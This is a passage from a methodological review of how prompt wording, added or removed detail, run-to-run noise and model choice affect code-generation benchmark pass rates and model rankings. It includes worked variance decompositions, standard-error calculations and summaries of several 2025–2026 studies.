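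However, the added detail often includes the solution method. One ParEval problem is to compute running totals, so the input 1, 7 and 4 should produce 1, 8 and 12. The original prompt contains little more than this. A 25-word summary of the detailed prompt adds instructions to divide the input into chunks, add up each chunk separately, and then adjust the results using the totals of the earlier chunks. A model that receives this summary no longer has to work out how to divide the job between cores, so its higher pass rate is evidence that it can follow a plan but not that it could have devised one.

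The most detailed prompts also favour the model in the table, Qwen2.5-Coder 14B. Zi and colleagues required the model to reach a pass@1 of at least 80% on each of these prompts, and rewrote the 19 of 60 OpenMP prompts that fell short. The 96.7% is therefore partly a result of this selection. The 200-word summaries come from the same prompts, so the selection affects them too, though less directly.

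Zi and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to clear descriptions of inputs and outputs, instructions for unusual cases, and step-by-step plans. They based this on labelling the contents of the summaries and finding which topics became more common as the summaries got longer. Because the longer summaries added several kinds of detail at once, this method can't show how much each kind contributed. They propose removing one kind at a time in a future test.

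More detail didn't always help. On HumanEval, the model's pass rate fell by about six points, or ten problems, from the 200-word summaries to the most detailed prompts. The researchers suggest that repetition may have distracted it. The model wrote only one program per problem, so some of the drop could be chance. It also already solved 86.6% of the problems with HumanEval's original prompts, so there was less to gain than on ParEval.

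### When leaving details out helps

In *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026) tested changes in wording and in information on the same problems. They used GPT-5-mini to write three altered versions of almost every problem in HumanEval and in a set of 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems. One version had typing and formatting errors, one used vaguer words and names, and one left out a single requirement, such as the largest possible input. They then tested ten models, from CodeLlama 7B to GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, generating one program per prompt. The table gives the average change in pass rate, in percentage points.

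| Change to the prompt | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Typing and formatting errors | −1.1 | −0.4 |
| Vaguer words and names | −7.1 | −0.2 |
| One requirement removed | −11.8 | −0.9 |

(The first figure is the average of the ten models' changes; the paper's text gives −1.5.)

On HumanEval, removing a requirement lowered pass rates roughly ten times as much as adding typing errors. The vaguer versions changed the wording in ways that also lost some information. The researchers replaced "sort" with "arrange", which keeps the general idea but is less precise, and gave functions and parameters less informative names.

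All three changes had little average effect on LiveCodeBench. Akli and colleagues attribute this to redundancy. A HumanEval problem has one short description, so a deleted fact may appear nowhere else. LiveCodeBench's contest problems also have input rules, limits and examples, from which a model can often recover a missing fact. For example, one altered problem no longer says that the numbers in an array must be positive and all different, but the rest of the statement still mentions "distinct elements", and the sample answers show roughly which arrays are allowed.

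Pass rates with the original prompts were also lower on LiveCodeBench, averaging 24% across the models compared with 73% on HumanEval, so they had less room to fall. But this doesn't explain the whole difference, because removing a requirement reduced pass rates by about 16% of their original value on HumanEval and only 4% on LiveCodeBench.

Average pass rates on LiveCodeBench changed little, but many individual results changed. With vaguer wording, GPT-5-mini solved 62 problems it had failed and failed 62 it had solved, so its pass rate stayed at 52.5%. Across the ten models, removing a requirement led to 294 new successes and 387 new failures.

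Akli and colleagues think that some of the new successes occur because the original text makes a model recall the wrong solution. In one problem, a traveller must visit every city on a road network with no loops, but need not return to the start. The shortest distance is twice the total length of the roads, minus the length of the longest route between two cities. With the original prompt, a model subtracted only the longest single road. It used the right formula after the sentence limiting each road's length to a billion was removed. The researchers argue that the large limit, alongside a warning about very large numbers in one of the examples, led the model towards the wrong formula.

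They found similar explanations for many other cases. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 54 problems only after they removed a requirement. They attributed 21 of the original failures to text that led the model to read the input in the wrong format, and 19 to a limit that suggested the wrong algorithm. They think vaguer wording, such as a renamed variable or "resource" in place of "currency", can stop a model from copying a familiar but unsuitable solution.

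These explanations are plausible, but the researchers wrote them after seeing which programs passed, and chance could produce much the same pattern. Their totals imply that typing errors led to about 296 new successes on LiveCodeBench, almost exactly as many as removing a requirement did. Typing errors don't remove misleading facts, so many of the new successes may come from borderline problems where almost any edit to the prompt can lead the model to write a different program.

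Some problems improved for several models. This is Akli and colleagues' best evidence that the improvements were not due to chance, but it is weak evidence that particular words or requirements were misleading. Vaguer wording led to new successes for at least two models on 69 problems, and removing a requirement did so on 27. If each model's new successes had been scattered at random over the 1,055 problems, the expected numbers would have been about 58 and 31. Running the original and altered prompts many times on these problems would be a better test. The researchers describe their study as exploratory and say that controlled experiments are needed to confirm the causes.

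The new failures give clearer evidence that information matters. Removing a requirement caused 387 new failures on LiveCodeBench, about 50 more than typing errors did, while the two changes produced almost the same number of new successes. So removing requirements did some harm even on contest problems, though much less than on HumanEval.

### What this means for contest problems and newer models

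Tone and typing errors usually had small effects in these experiments, but missing or added facts could change pass rates by tens of points on short function-writing tasks. Threatening language may be an exception among the wording changes, because its effect could be anywhere from very small to about 12 points. Ma and colleagues' 40-point figure for Qwen2.5-Coder 7B isn't comparable with these, because it averages the size of the change on each problem, so gains and losses don't cancel out.

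The large effects of adding information probably don't carry over to contest problems, because contest statements already specify the input, output and limits and include examples. The most useful thing left to add is the algorithm. For Backspace, a prompt as detailed as Zi and colleagues' fullest ones would spell out the fast method, which compares the strings from the end. This would probably raise pass rates a great deal, but the benchmark would no longer measure whether a model can find the method. None of these experiments tested such hints on contest problems.

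On LiveCodeBench, the gap between the best and worst models was much larger than the effect of any change Akli and colleagues made to the prompts. Pass rates with the original prompts ranged from 6.8% for StarCoder2 15B to 52.5% for GPT-5-mini, and no change moved any model's pass rate by more than 4.0 points. But GPT-5-mini led Claude Sonnet 4 by only 1.4 points, and removing one requirement from each problem put Claude 1.1 points ahead.

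The strongest models in any of these experiments, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, both date from 2025. GPT-5-mini had the highest pass rate on LiveCodeBench and also the largest drop in percentage points when a requirement was missing, from 52.5% to 48.5%. CodeLlama 34B fell by only two points, from 13.6% to 11.6%, but that was about 15% of its original pass rate, compared with 8% for GPT-5-mini. Newer models might be better at inferring missing facts from the rest of a problem statement, or they might follow the incomplete statement more literally. Testing this would require contest problems that the newer models don't already solve almost every time, and several attempts with each version of the prompt.

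## How to separate the prompt, the model, their pairing and chance

A variance decomposition tests the variance reading of the claim, on which prompts account for more of the spread in scores than models do. It starts by writing each score as a sum:

score = overall mean + prompt term + model term + interaction + error

The prompt term is a prompt's average over all the models minus the overall mean. The difference between two prompt terms is the prompt effect. The model term is a model's average over all the prompts minus the overall mean. The interaction is what a particular pairing adds or takes away beyond those two terms, and the error is chance.

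A sum of squares measures how much variation each part produces. For a grid with P prompts and M models:

- Prompt: M × the sum, over prompts, of (prompt average − overall mean)²
- Model: P × the sum, over models, of (model average − overall mean)²
- Interaction: the sum, over all scores, of (score − prompt average − model average + overall mean)²
- Total: the sum, over all scores, of (score − overall mean)²

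If every model has one score with every prompt, the variation from prompts, models and their interaction adds up exactly to the total, and dividing each part by the total gives its share. *SafetyRepro* (2026), which applies the method to alignment benchmarks, defines shares in the same way. With only one score per pairing, the interaction also includes random error, and separating the two requires repeated measurements of the same pairing.

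### Two worked examples

Neither Zheng and colleagues nor Jha and Jha split their scores this way. The calculations below are new and use only their published pass rates.

The first example uses the six scores that Zheng and colleagues report for a single program per problem on CodeContests.

| Prompt | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 405B | Prompt average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No added prompt | 17.0 | 23.2 | 27.8 | 22.67 |
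| Chain of thought | 25.5 | 25.5 | 25.1 | 25.37 |
| Model average | 21.25 | 24.35 | 26.45 | 24.02 |

The prompt averages are 1.35 points below and above the overall mean, so the prompt sum of squares is 3 × (1.35² + 1.35²) = 10.9. The model averages are 2.77 points below the mean, 0.33 above and 2.43 above, so the model sum of squares is 2 × (2.77² + 0.33² + 2.43²) = 27.4.

The interaction is the difference between each score and the score the averages predict. For GPT-4o without chain of thought, the predicted score is 22.67 + 21.25 − 24.02 = 19.9, but it scored 17.0, so its interaction is −2.9. The interactions for the two Llama models are +0.2 and +2.7. The second row has the same numbers with opposite signs, so the sum of squares is 2 × (2.9² + 0.2² + 2.7²) = 31.5.

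The total is 69.8, of which 16% belongs to the prompt, 39% to the model and 45% to the interaction. The variance reading is therefore false even in the grid where the prompt seemed to matter most. Adding the interaction to the prompt's share would raise it to 61%, but the interaction belongs equally to the model, whose share would rise to 84%. The 45% may be too high for a fixed prompt, because Zheng and colleagues may have chosen a different chain-of-thought prompt for each model.

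The second example uses the four pass rates from Jha and Jha. With the code-only prompt, GPT-4o scored 46.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 62.2%. With the plan-and-proof prompt, they scored 36.8% and 63.5%. The overall mean is 52.125%. The prompt averages each differ from it by 1.975 points, the model averages each differ by 10.725 points, and each interaction is 2.625 points in size. With four scores, the sums of squares are 4 × 1.975² = 15.6 for the prompt, 4 × 10.725² = 460.1 for the model and 4 × 2.625² = 27.6 for the interaction, or about 3%, 91% and 5% of the total.

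Prompts mattered at least as much in Jha and Jha's experiment as in the other one. Dividing each sum of squares by the number of scores makes the two grids comparable.

| Source | Zheng and colleagues, variance | Share | Jha and Jha, variance | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt | 1.8 | 16% | 3.9 | 3% |
| Model | 4.6 | 39% | 115.0 | 91% |
| Interaction | 5.2 | 45% | 6.9 | 5% |

The prompt and the interaction both produced slightly more variation in the second experiment. Their shares of the total variance are smaller only because the variance between models was 25 times as large.

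### Why a share depends on what is in the grid

An evaluator can change the shares by changing the list of models. Adding an invented fourth model that scores 2% with either prompt to the first grid moves the prompt's share from 16% to 1%, the model's from 39% to 95%, and the pairing's from 45% to 4%. Leaving out GPT-4o instead lowers the prompt's share to 0.4%, because one Llama model's gain nearly cancels the other's loss.

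The choice of prompts matters just as much. Ten prompts that differ only by a comma will have a prompt share near zero, while a set that includes one very bad prompt may have a large one. A share therefore describes the prompts and models in the experiment. Generalizing it to other prompts and models requires assuming that those tested are a fair sample, and even then a very small sample gives a poor estimate of the population's spread.

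*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on such decompositions, shows how imprecise the estimates are with few prompts and models. In its simulated data, three models rate language learners' responses using four prompts. The estimated variance is 0.053 between prompts (confidence interval 0.016 to 0.996) and 0.077 between models (0.020 to 4.136). The two worked examples have only two prompts each, so their shares are useful for describing those scores but have almost no use beyond that.

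### How far chance can move a score

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of noise in a benchmark score. One comes from the choice of problems, since a different set of equally suitable problems would give a different pass rate. The other is run-to-run variation. For a single model, the variances from these two sources add up to the total variance.

The standard error is the typical size of the resulting error in a score. If a model writes one program for each of N problems and has a pass rate p, the standard error from both sources together is

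√(p × (1 − p) / N)

With 165 problems and a pass rate of 25%, this is √(0.25 × 0.75 / 165) = 0.034, or 3.4 points. The part due to the choice of problems can't be larger than that. A 95% confidence interval extends about twice as far in each direction, from roughly 18% to 32%. The 0.4-point gap between the best and worst models in the chain-of-thought row is therefore too small to rank them.

In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured how much of this error comes from each source, using 99 recent LeetCode problems. They ran 16 models with two prompts, five times each, at a temperature of 0.3. On average, a model's result was the same on all five runs for about 80% of the problems, so most of the uncertainty came from the choice of problems. Even unlimited repetition would narrow the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the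 model that would gain the most.

It is also a mistake to treat five runs on each of 99 problems as 495 independent results. Zhou and colleagues found that this makes the confidence interval about half as wide as it should be for predicting performance on new problems. For predicting performance on the same 99 problems if they were run again, the interval is about twice as wide as it should be.

Run-to-run variation also adds to every sum of squares in a grid. If it contributes a variance of s² to each score, then in a grid with two prompts and three models it adds on average s² to the prompt sum, 2s² to the model sum and 2s² to the interaction. The median run-to-run variance in Zhou and colleagues' data is about 0.05 per problem. With one program for each of 165 problems, that gives a standard error of 1.7 points, so s² is about 3. Run-to-run variation would then account for about 3 of the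 10.9 in the prompt sum, 6 of the 27.4 in the model sum and 6 of the 31.5 in the interaction.

This estimate is rough, because the models and problems are different, and Zheng and colleagues may have averaged over more than one program per problem, which would reduce the noise. But it suggests that chance didn't create most of the interaction. Subtracting the estimated noise leaves shares of about 14%, 39% and 47%, close to the original ones.

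### Comparing two models on the same problems

Scores from different sets of problems are hard to compare because one set may be easier. If two models attempt the same problems, an unusually hard set lowers both scores and affects the gap much less. The variance of the gap between models A and B is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 × Cov(A, B)

The last term, the covariance, is large when the models tend to solve the same problems. An unpaired comparison leaves it out. For two models with pass rates near 25% on 165 problems, the unpaired standard error of the gap is 3.4 × √2, or about 4.8 points, so a gap has to exceed 9 points to be statistically significant. Wang compared a very large number of model pairs and found that, on many benchmarks, the paired standard error of the gap is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. By that rule of thumb, a gap of 6.6 points would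 be significant.

Wang's own example is HumanEval, at a pass rate of 50%.

| Comparison | Smallest significant gap (points) |
| --- | --- |
| Unpaired, one program per problem | 11 |
| Unpaired, averaged over many programs | 8 |
| Paired, one program per problem | 8 |
| Paired, averaged over many programs | 2–4 |

Averaging helps most in the last row. Zhou and colleagues found that repetition does little, but they measured the error in a single model's score, where the difficulty of the problems dominates. Pairing results by problem removes much of the effect of that difficulty, and run-to-run variation is then often the largest source of error left. On CRUXEval, a benchmark about understanding code, Wang found that the choice of problems contributed more noise than run-to-run variation at a temperature of 0.2, but less at 0.8.

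If Wang's rule of thumb also holds when comparing two prompts on one model, GPT-4o's gain of 8.5 points from chain of thought in Zheng and colleagues' test is probably real. The Llama models' changes of +2.3 and −2.7 points could easily be due to chance, unless the scores are averages over many programs.

An evaluator who has results for each problem can use McNemar's test, as Padiyar and colleagues did for o4-mini. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) also uses it, because the same 164 problems appear with every prompt. The result is significant if the number of problems gained minus the number lost, divided by the square root of gains plus losses, is about 2 or more in either direction.

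Jha and Jha don't report how many results changed, but their totals are almost enough to judge significance. GPT-4o's net loss of 29 problems, from 145 to 116, is significant if it solved at least 22 of the same problems with both prompts. The two sets of solved problems would overlap by about 53 even if they were independent, so the loss is very unlikely to be due to chance. Claude's net gain of four problems would be significant only if no more than four results changed in total, which is hard to believe because its compile errors alone rose by 22.

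An interaction between prompt and model is harder to establish than a gap between two scores, because it is a difference between two differences and so combines the run-to-run errors of four scores. If each score has an error of 1.7 points, the standard error of the interaction is twice that, or about 3.5 points. Chain of thought changed GPT-4o's score by 11.2 points more than it changed Llama 3.1 405B's, so that interaction is probably more than run-to-run variation, although it is also the largest of the three that could be picked from the grid.

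### More problems, more prompts or more runs

None of these standard errors allows for the choice of prompt. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gives a general formula with terms for problems, prompts, models, temperatures and runs. For one model at one temperature, it comes down to

error variance = A/N + B/V + C/(N × V) + D/(N × V × R)

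N is the number of problems, V is the number of prompts, and R is the number of runs for each problem-prompt pair. A is the variance between problems, B is the variance between prompts in the model's average score, C is the variance from particular prompts suiting particular problems, and D is the variance between runs. The square root of the result is the standard error.

Each term shrinks only when the evaluator increases the number in its denominator. In an invented example, A is 0.12, C is 0.02 and D is 0.05. The model's average score varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, so B is 0.03², or 0.0009.

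| Problems | Prompts | Runs | Programs | Standard error (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 165 | 1 | 1 | 165 | 4.5 |
| 165 | 1 | 10 | 1,650 | 4.2 |
| 1,650 | 1 | 1 | 1,650 | 3.2 |
| 165 | 10 | 1 | 1,650 | 2.9 |

The last three designs need the same number of programs, but repeating the runs is nearly a waste. With a single prompt, the error can never fall below 3 points, however many problems the benchmark has. An evaluator who ignores the prompt term will report a smaller and smaller error as the benchmark grows, while the real error stops shrinking. Messing found that the usual standard errors in two applications, judging safety and judging political ideology, were 53% to 70% smaller than they should have been. (These involve models as judges, which contest problems don't need.)

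The formula changes for a gap between two models tested with the same problems and prompts. Anything that raises or lowers both scores equally cancels, including the prompt effect. The error that remains comes from the interactions of the model with the problems and with the prompts, and from chance:

error variance of the gap = 2 × [E/N + F/V + G/(N × V) + D/(N × V × R)]

E is the variance from particular models suiting particular problems, F is the variance from particular models suiting particular prompts, and G is the variance from particular combinations of model, problem and prompt. A large prompt effect doesn't distort a comparison between models if it is the same for every model, but F makes it risky to compare them on a single prompt.

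The worked examples give a rough idea of the size of the pairing effect. Claude's leads over GPT-4o, 16.2 and 26.7 points, have a standard deviation of 7.4 points, which is small beside their average of 21.5. In Zheng and colleagues' grid, the corresponding standard deviation, taken over the three pairs of models, is 5.6 points, while the average gaps are only 2.1, 3.1 and 5.2 points. A single prompt was enough to find the better model in the first experiment but not in the second, even though the pairings varied by a similar amount.

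### Published decompositions outside programming

The strongest result for prompts comes from creative writing. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models ten prompts asking for uses for a plastic bottle. They drew 100 responses for each pairing of model and prompt, enough to separate the model-prompt interaction from run-to-run variation. An automated system rated the ideas for originality, and the researchers also counted them.

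| Source | Originality | Number of ideas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Interaction | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Run-to-run variation | 10.6% | 33.7% |

(The 10.8% is the remainder after the other three.)

The prompt's share was 36% for originality but only 4% for the number of ideas in the same responses. Some prompts included cues to be creative, a highly creative persona or a warning against generic ideas, so they directly encouraged originality. None addressed the number of ideas. Contest problems already state their goal, which is one reason not to assume the 36% applies to pass rates.

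Haase and colleagues report a narrow confidence interval for that share, from 35.8% to 37.1%. They calculated it by resampling the responses within each pairing of model and prompt. The interval accounts for run-to-run variation but not for the choice of the ten prompts and 12 models. Four of the ten prompts were minor variations, such as spelling errors and a change of order. With a different set of prompts, the share could easily fall far outside the interval.

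Prompts play a much smaller role in Messing's decompositions. On questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the question terms accounted for about 80% of the error variance, the interaction between question and model for 10.5%, the choice of model for 6.7% and all the prompt terms together for 2.7%. Average accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompts. On AILuminate, a safety benchmark in which other models judge the responses, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8%, the interaction between prompt and judge for 12.4% and prompt wording alone for less than 0.5%.

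These figures aren't comparable with the creative-writing ones. Messing splits up the error in an average score, after dividing each variance by the number of questions, prompts or models in the design, while Haase and colleagues split up the variation in individual responses. Messing's prompt variants must also keep the same answer format and level of reasoning. Switching from a direct answer to chain of thought counts as a separate design choice, so the 2.7% excludes the kind of change that Zheng and colleagues tested. The split in *Brittlebench* (2026) differs again, because it treats each altered prompt as belonging to one question.

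*ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) ran two experiments 30 times each on six tasks, including the programming benchmark HumanEval. One experiment gave GPT-4.1 Nano ten reasoning strategies, from a direct request to elaborate searches with many calls to the model. The other gave 12 models the same direct prompts. Average scores varied more across models (0.23 to 0.76) than across strategies (0.09 to 0.45). Because *ReasonBENCH* tested the different strategies on only one model, it can't show how strategy and model interact.

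The task, the question, the system, their combinations and, to a small extent, token use explained about three quarters of the variation in individual results. Repeat effects accounted for only 1.2% in the strategy experiment and 0.6% in the model experiment. Chance may have mattered more than these figures suggest, because a repeat effect here is a whole run going better or worse than usual. If a model solves one question in one run and a different one in the next, its average stays the same and the change counts as unexplained variation, which was about 25% of the total in both experiments. Setting the temperature to zero didn't reliably reduce the variation between repeated runs.

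### The nearest results for code

No published study appears to divide code pass rates into shares for prompt wording, model, their pairing and chance. Deaconu and colleagues came close in their study of flattering and threatening prompts, since their statistical model includes prompt, model, difficulty and every interaction between them. But their 1.5% figure for framing leaves out the variation due to the other factors, so it isn't comparable with the shares above.

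*Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) decomposes the variation in coding agents' results on the public leaderboards for two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0. A coding agent combines a model with a scaffold, the program that supplies the model's prompts, tools and retries. Bulut measured ability in log odds, so the decomposition does not give shares of the variation in pass rates.

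| Data | Model | Scaffold | Pairing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified, all 166 runs | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 35 overlapping runs | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 88% | 8% | 4% |

The first row is unreliable because 93 of the 111 models appear with only one scaffold. If a strong model has run only in one good scaffold, the data can't show how much each contributed to the result. The second row includes only models that ran in at least two scaffolds, and scaffolds that ran with at least two models. It has ten of each, so its uncertainty ranges are still wide, from 54% to 93% for the model and from 2% to 39% for the scaffold.

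The pairing matters in some cases even though its share is small. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had its best result, 53%, in an agent from the company EPAM, while GPT-4o resolved only 26% of tasks in that agent and 38% to 39% in two others. A scaffold changes much more than the prompt's wording, so wording alone would probably have a smaller share. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) found that the scaffold affected cost more than accuracy for openly available models.

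Factors other than prompts and scaffolds can also make a model's share small. *DSL-Bench* (2026) tested seven models on 18 specialised programming languages. The language accounted for 77% of the variation in whether programs worked correctly, and the model for 8%. Adding a factor that makes a large difference to results shrinks every other share, as the invented weak model did in the first worked example.

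Zhou and colleagues published scores for all 16 models with both a detailed and a minimal prompt, which is enough to do the missing calculation for one pair of prompts. Applying the same formulas to those 32 averages attributes 99.5% of the variation to the model, 0.1% to the prompt and 0.4% to the interaction. All three shares include whatever run-to-run variation remains in the averages.

Those numbers are lopsided partly because the models' averages range from 31% to 86%, and partly because the two prompts are so similar. Both ask for an efficient solution and forbid any explanation, and neither asks for a written plan. With only the three best models (o4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-R1), the model's share drops to 88%. But these three models' averages differ by only about two points on 99 problems, so most of the variation in that calculation may be due to chance.

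## Whether prompts change which model ranks first

Several studies have measured how often changing the prompt changes the ranking of models, but few of them tested code generation.

### Measuring agreement between rankings

The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which ignores the scores and compares only the order. For K models ranked under two prompts, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (K × (K² − 1))

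where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The table gives invented pass rates for four models, with each prompt's rank correlation to the first.

| Prompt | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D | Correlation with prompt 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60 | 52 | 50 | 20 | |
| 2 | 45 | 37 | 35 | 5 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 60 | 50 | 52 | 20 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 51 | 52 | 50 | 20 | 0.8 |

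Prompt 2 lowers every model's score by 15 points without changing their order, so the rank correlation is 1. A complete reversal would give −1. With prompt 3, B and C swap places. Each moves by one rank, so Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. Prompt 4 also gives 0.8, but it swaps A and B, which changes which model ranks first. A high rank correlation therefore doesn't guarantee that the same model stays first.

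Kendall's correlation is instead the share of model pairs that keep their order between two rankings minus the share that reverse. Swapping two adjacent models in a ranking of four reverses one of the six pairs, which gives 0.67. A related measure, Kendall's W, measures agreement among any number of rankings on a scale from 0 to 1. For 100 rankings, W is almost the same as the average Spearman correlation between them.

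Two models swap places only if the new prompt favours the one behind by more than the gap between them.

In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) found that changing the prompt changed models' scores but not their order. They tested six models on seven benchmarks from HELM, a Stanford project that normally evaluates models with one fixed prompt. The benchmarks cover general knowledge, science, school mathematics and medicine, and none involves writing code. The table gives average scores in percent.

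| Prompt | o3 Mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 4B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HELM's standard prompt | 70.9 | 64.8 | 61.4 | 61.0 | 57.2 | 47.8 |
| Chain of thought | 72.7 | 69.4 | 66.2 | 65.7 | 64.0 | 59.0 |

Every model improved, Qwen3 4B by 11 points, but their ranking did not change. The ranking was also the same with the three other prompting methods tested, two of which search automatically for good worked examples.

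Rankings on individual benchmarks were less stable, changing on five of the seven when Aali and colleagues gave each model its best-performing prompt. On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, o3 Mini led Claude by 77.1% to 76.3% with the standard prompt, but Claude led by 80.6% to 78.4% when each model had its best prompt. Each score has a 95% confidence interval of about 3 points either way, so either lead could be due to chance.

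The change on MedCalc-Bench, which tests medical calculations, is harder to dismiss. With the standard prompt, o3 Mini scored 34.0% and Claude 21.0%. With the best prompts, Claude scored 35.3% and o3 Mini 34.7%, which is a tie. Claude, running without its reasoning mode, gained 14 points when asked to reason step by step, while o3 Mini is a reasoning model and had little to gain. A large gap can close when a prompt gets one model to do what the other already does. The gap between GPT-4o and the larger Llama models on CodeContests narrowed in a similar way, although none of those was a reasoning model.

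### Typing errors, quotation marks and answer labels

*Brittlebench*, first posted in March 2026, tests prompt changes that shouldn't matter. Its 15 alterations include typos, paraphrases, an added persona, and five spaces or quotation marks at each end of the prompt. The researchers ranked six open-weight models (three Qwen3 and three Llama) before and after each alteration, mainly on multiple-choice benchmarks. A single alteration changed the ranking in 63% of cases.

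That figure counts any change in the ranking, even two adjacent models swapping places near the bottom. Among six models, one such swap still leaves a rank correlation of 0.94. Without worked examples in the prompt, the average correlation was 0.91 for extra spaces around punctuation, equivalent to a swap or two per task. It was 0.67 for quotation marks and 0.63 for blank lines, about the same as if the top model dropped to fourth place. The researchers ran each prompt only once, so these correlations can't be compared with those from repeating the original prompt.

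First place was much more stable than you might expect from the 63%, at least in the averages over six multiple-choice benchmarks. Qwen3 32B came first with the original prompts (81.5%) and with 14 of the 15 alterations. Adding five spaces at each end was the exception. It lowered Qwen3 32B's average to 76.1% and put Qwen3 8B first with 78.5%. Llama 3.1 8B, more than 20 points behind the next model, came last every time.

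*There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026), an audit, reports a much larger effect on which model ranks first. Parupudi tested 12 open-weight models on 3,679 multiple-choice questions in 26 configurations that an evaluator could reasonably use. The configurations differ in the order of the options, the prompt format, and how the harness determines which option the model chose. The harness can either take the choice from the model's written answer or select the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, which is called likelihood scoring.

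Four of the 12 models came first in at least one configuration. Gemma 4 31B came first in 16 configurations and Qwen3 14B in eight, usually by around 100 questions or more. Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B came first in one configuration each, by one and three questions. Those two results could easily have been reversed, but Mixtral's high rank is still surprising because it ranked 11th in the reference configuration and reached the top two only with likelihood scoring.

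Whether Gemma or Qwen scored higher often depended on how the options were labeled. When the options had letters in the plain format, Gemma won with all six orderings, and when they had digits, Qwen won with all six. Qwen had trailed by 8 points in the reference configuration, so changes in ranking weren't limited to closely matched models. But Parupudi did not separate wrong answers from answers that the harness couldn't parse, so some of Gemma's losses may come from how it wrote its answers.

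The audit also shows how the gap between two models' pass rates affects whether their order holds when the prompt changes. Each row of this table compares two models that were next to each other in the reference ranking.

| Higher-ranked model | Lower-ranked model | Gap (points) | Configurations that reverse them, out of 26 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 4 12B | Qwen3 14B | 0.1 | 21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mixtral 8x7B | 1.3 | 19 |
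| Gemma 4 31B | Llama 3.3 70B | 4.8 | 8 |
| Qwen3 4B | Gemma 4 E4B | 4.8 | 12 |
| Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 4B | 5.2 | 1 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Llama 3.2 3B | 8.2 | 0 |

Wider gaps between two models' pass rates generally mean fewer ranking reversals, but a gap of about 5 points was an almost reliable guide to the ranking for one pair and hardly any guide for another.

On average, the Kendall correlation between the reference ranking and another configuration's ranking was 0.42, so about 29% of model pairs switched order. I wouldn't expect rankings in contest programming to change this much. The scoring method lowered the models' scores more than anything else in the audit, and likelihood scoring needs a list of options, which a programming problem doesn't have. Parupudi didn't test code and makes no claim about it.

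### Rankings on code tasks

*Re-evaluating Code LLM Benchmarks Under Semantic Mutation* (Pan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on how prompts affect model rankings on code tasks. The researchers made 100 similar prompt templates for each of eight tasks by rephrasing sentences, changing capital letters and replacing section markers. They ran ten open-weight models of 7 to 34 billion parameters on all of the templates. The models predicted what programs do, looked for defects and wrote tests, but they didn't write solutions to problems. The researchers left out HumanEval and MBPP because the prompts in those benchmarks are too simple to vary much.

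The table gives Kendall's W across the 100 templates, first for all ten models and then for the three sizes of CodeLlama alone.

| Task | All ten models | CodeLlama 7B, 13B and 34B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predict a program's input | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Predict a program's output | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Write tests for a program | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Write tests that reach a given line | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Write tests that reach a given branch | 0.86 | 0.89 |
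| Write tests that follow a given path | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Decide whether a function has a defect | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Write tests from a bug report | 0.94 | 0.49 |

Rankings from different templates agree strongly on most tasks when all ten models are included, partly because some models are much better than others. Agreement can be far weaker within a model family. For two models, W, the measure of agreement, is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of templates under which a given model ranks first. For Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, W was 0.06 on writing tests from bug reports, so one model ranked first under about 62 of the 100 templates. A single template would therefore have given an evaluator little basis for choosing between them. On predicting outputs, W for the same pair was 1, so the same model ranked first under all 100 templates.

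Defect detection is the exception, but I don't think we can learn much about prompts from it. In the examples that Pan and colleagues print from this task, accuracies are between 42% and 58% on 100 functions, and guessing would score 50%. If none of the models can do the task, there is no real ranking for prompts to change.

The best templates for one model were rarely the best for another. For a typical pair of models, the two lists of ten best templates shared between 5% and 12% of their combined entries, compared with about 5% for lists drawn at random. Different templates may suit different models, or many templates may be about equally good, so that chance decides which rank highest. But Pan and colleagues found a statistically significant template effect when they repeated one task five times at each of several temperatures, so chance can't be the whole explanation for that task.

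*TREAT* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on writing code for problems from the practice sites GeeksforGeeks and HackerRank. Each model was given three versions of each prompt, one based on existing benchmarks and two paraphrased by GPT-4o. Averaged over the three versions, GPT-5 had a pass@1 of 89.9%, followed by o3-mini (79.9%), GPT-4.1 (76.8%), o4-mini (74.2%), Claude Sonnet 4 (74.0%) and Grok 3 Mini (73.4%).

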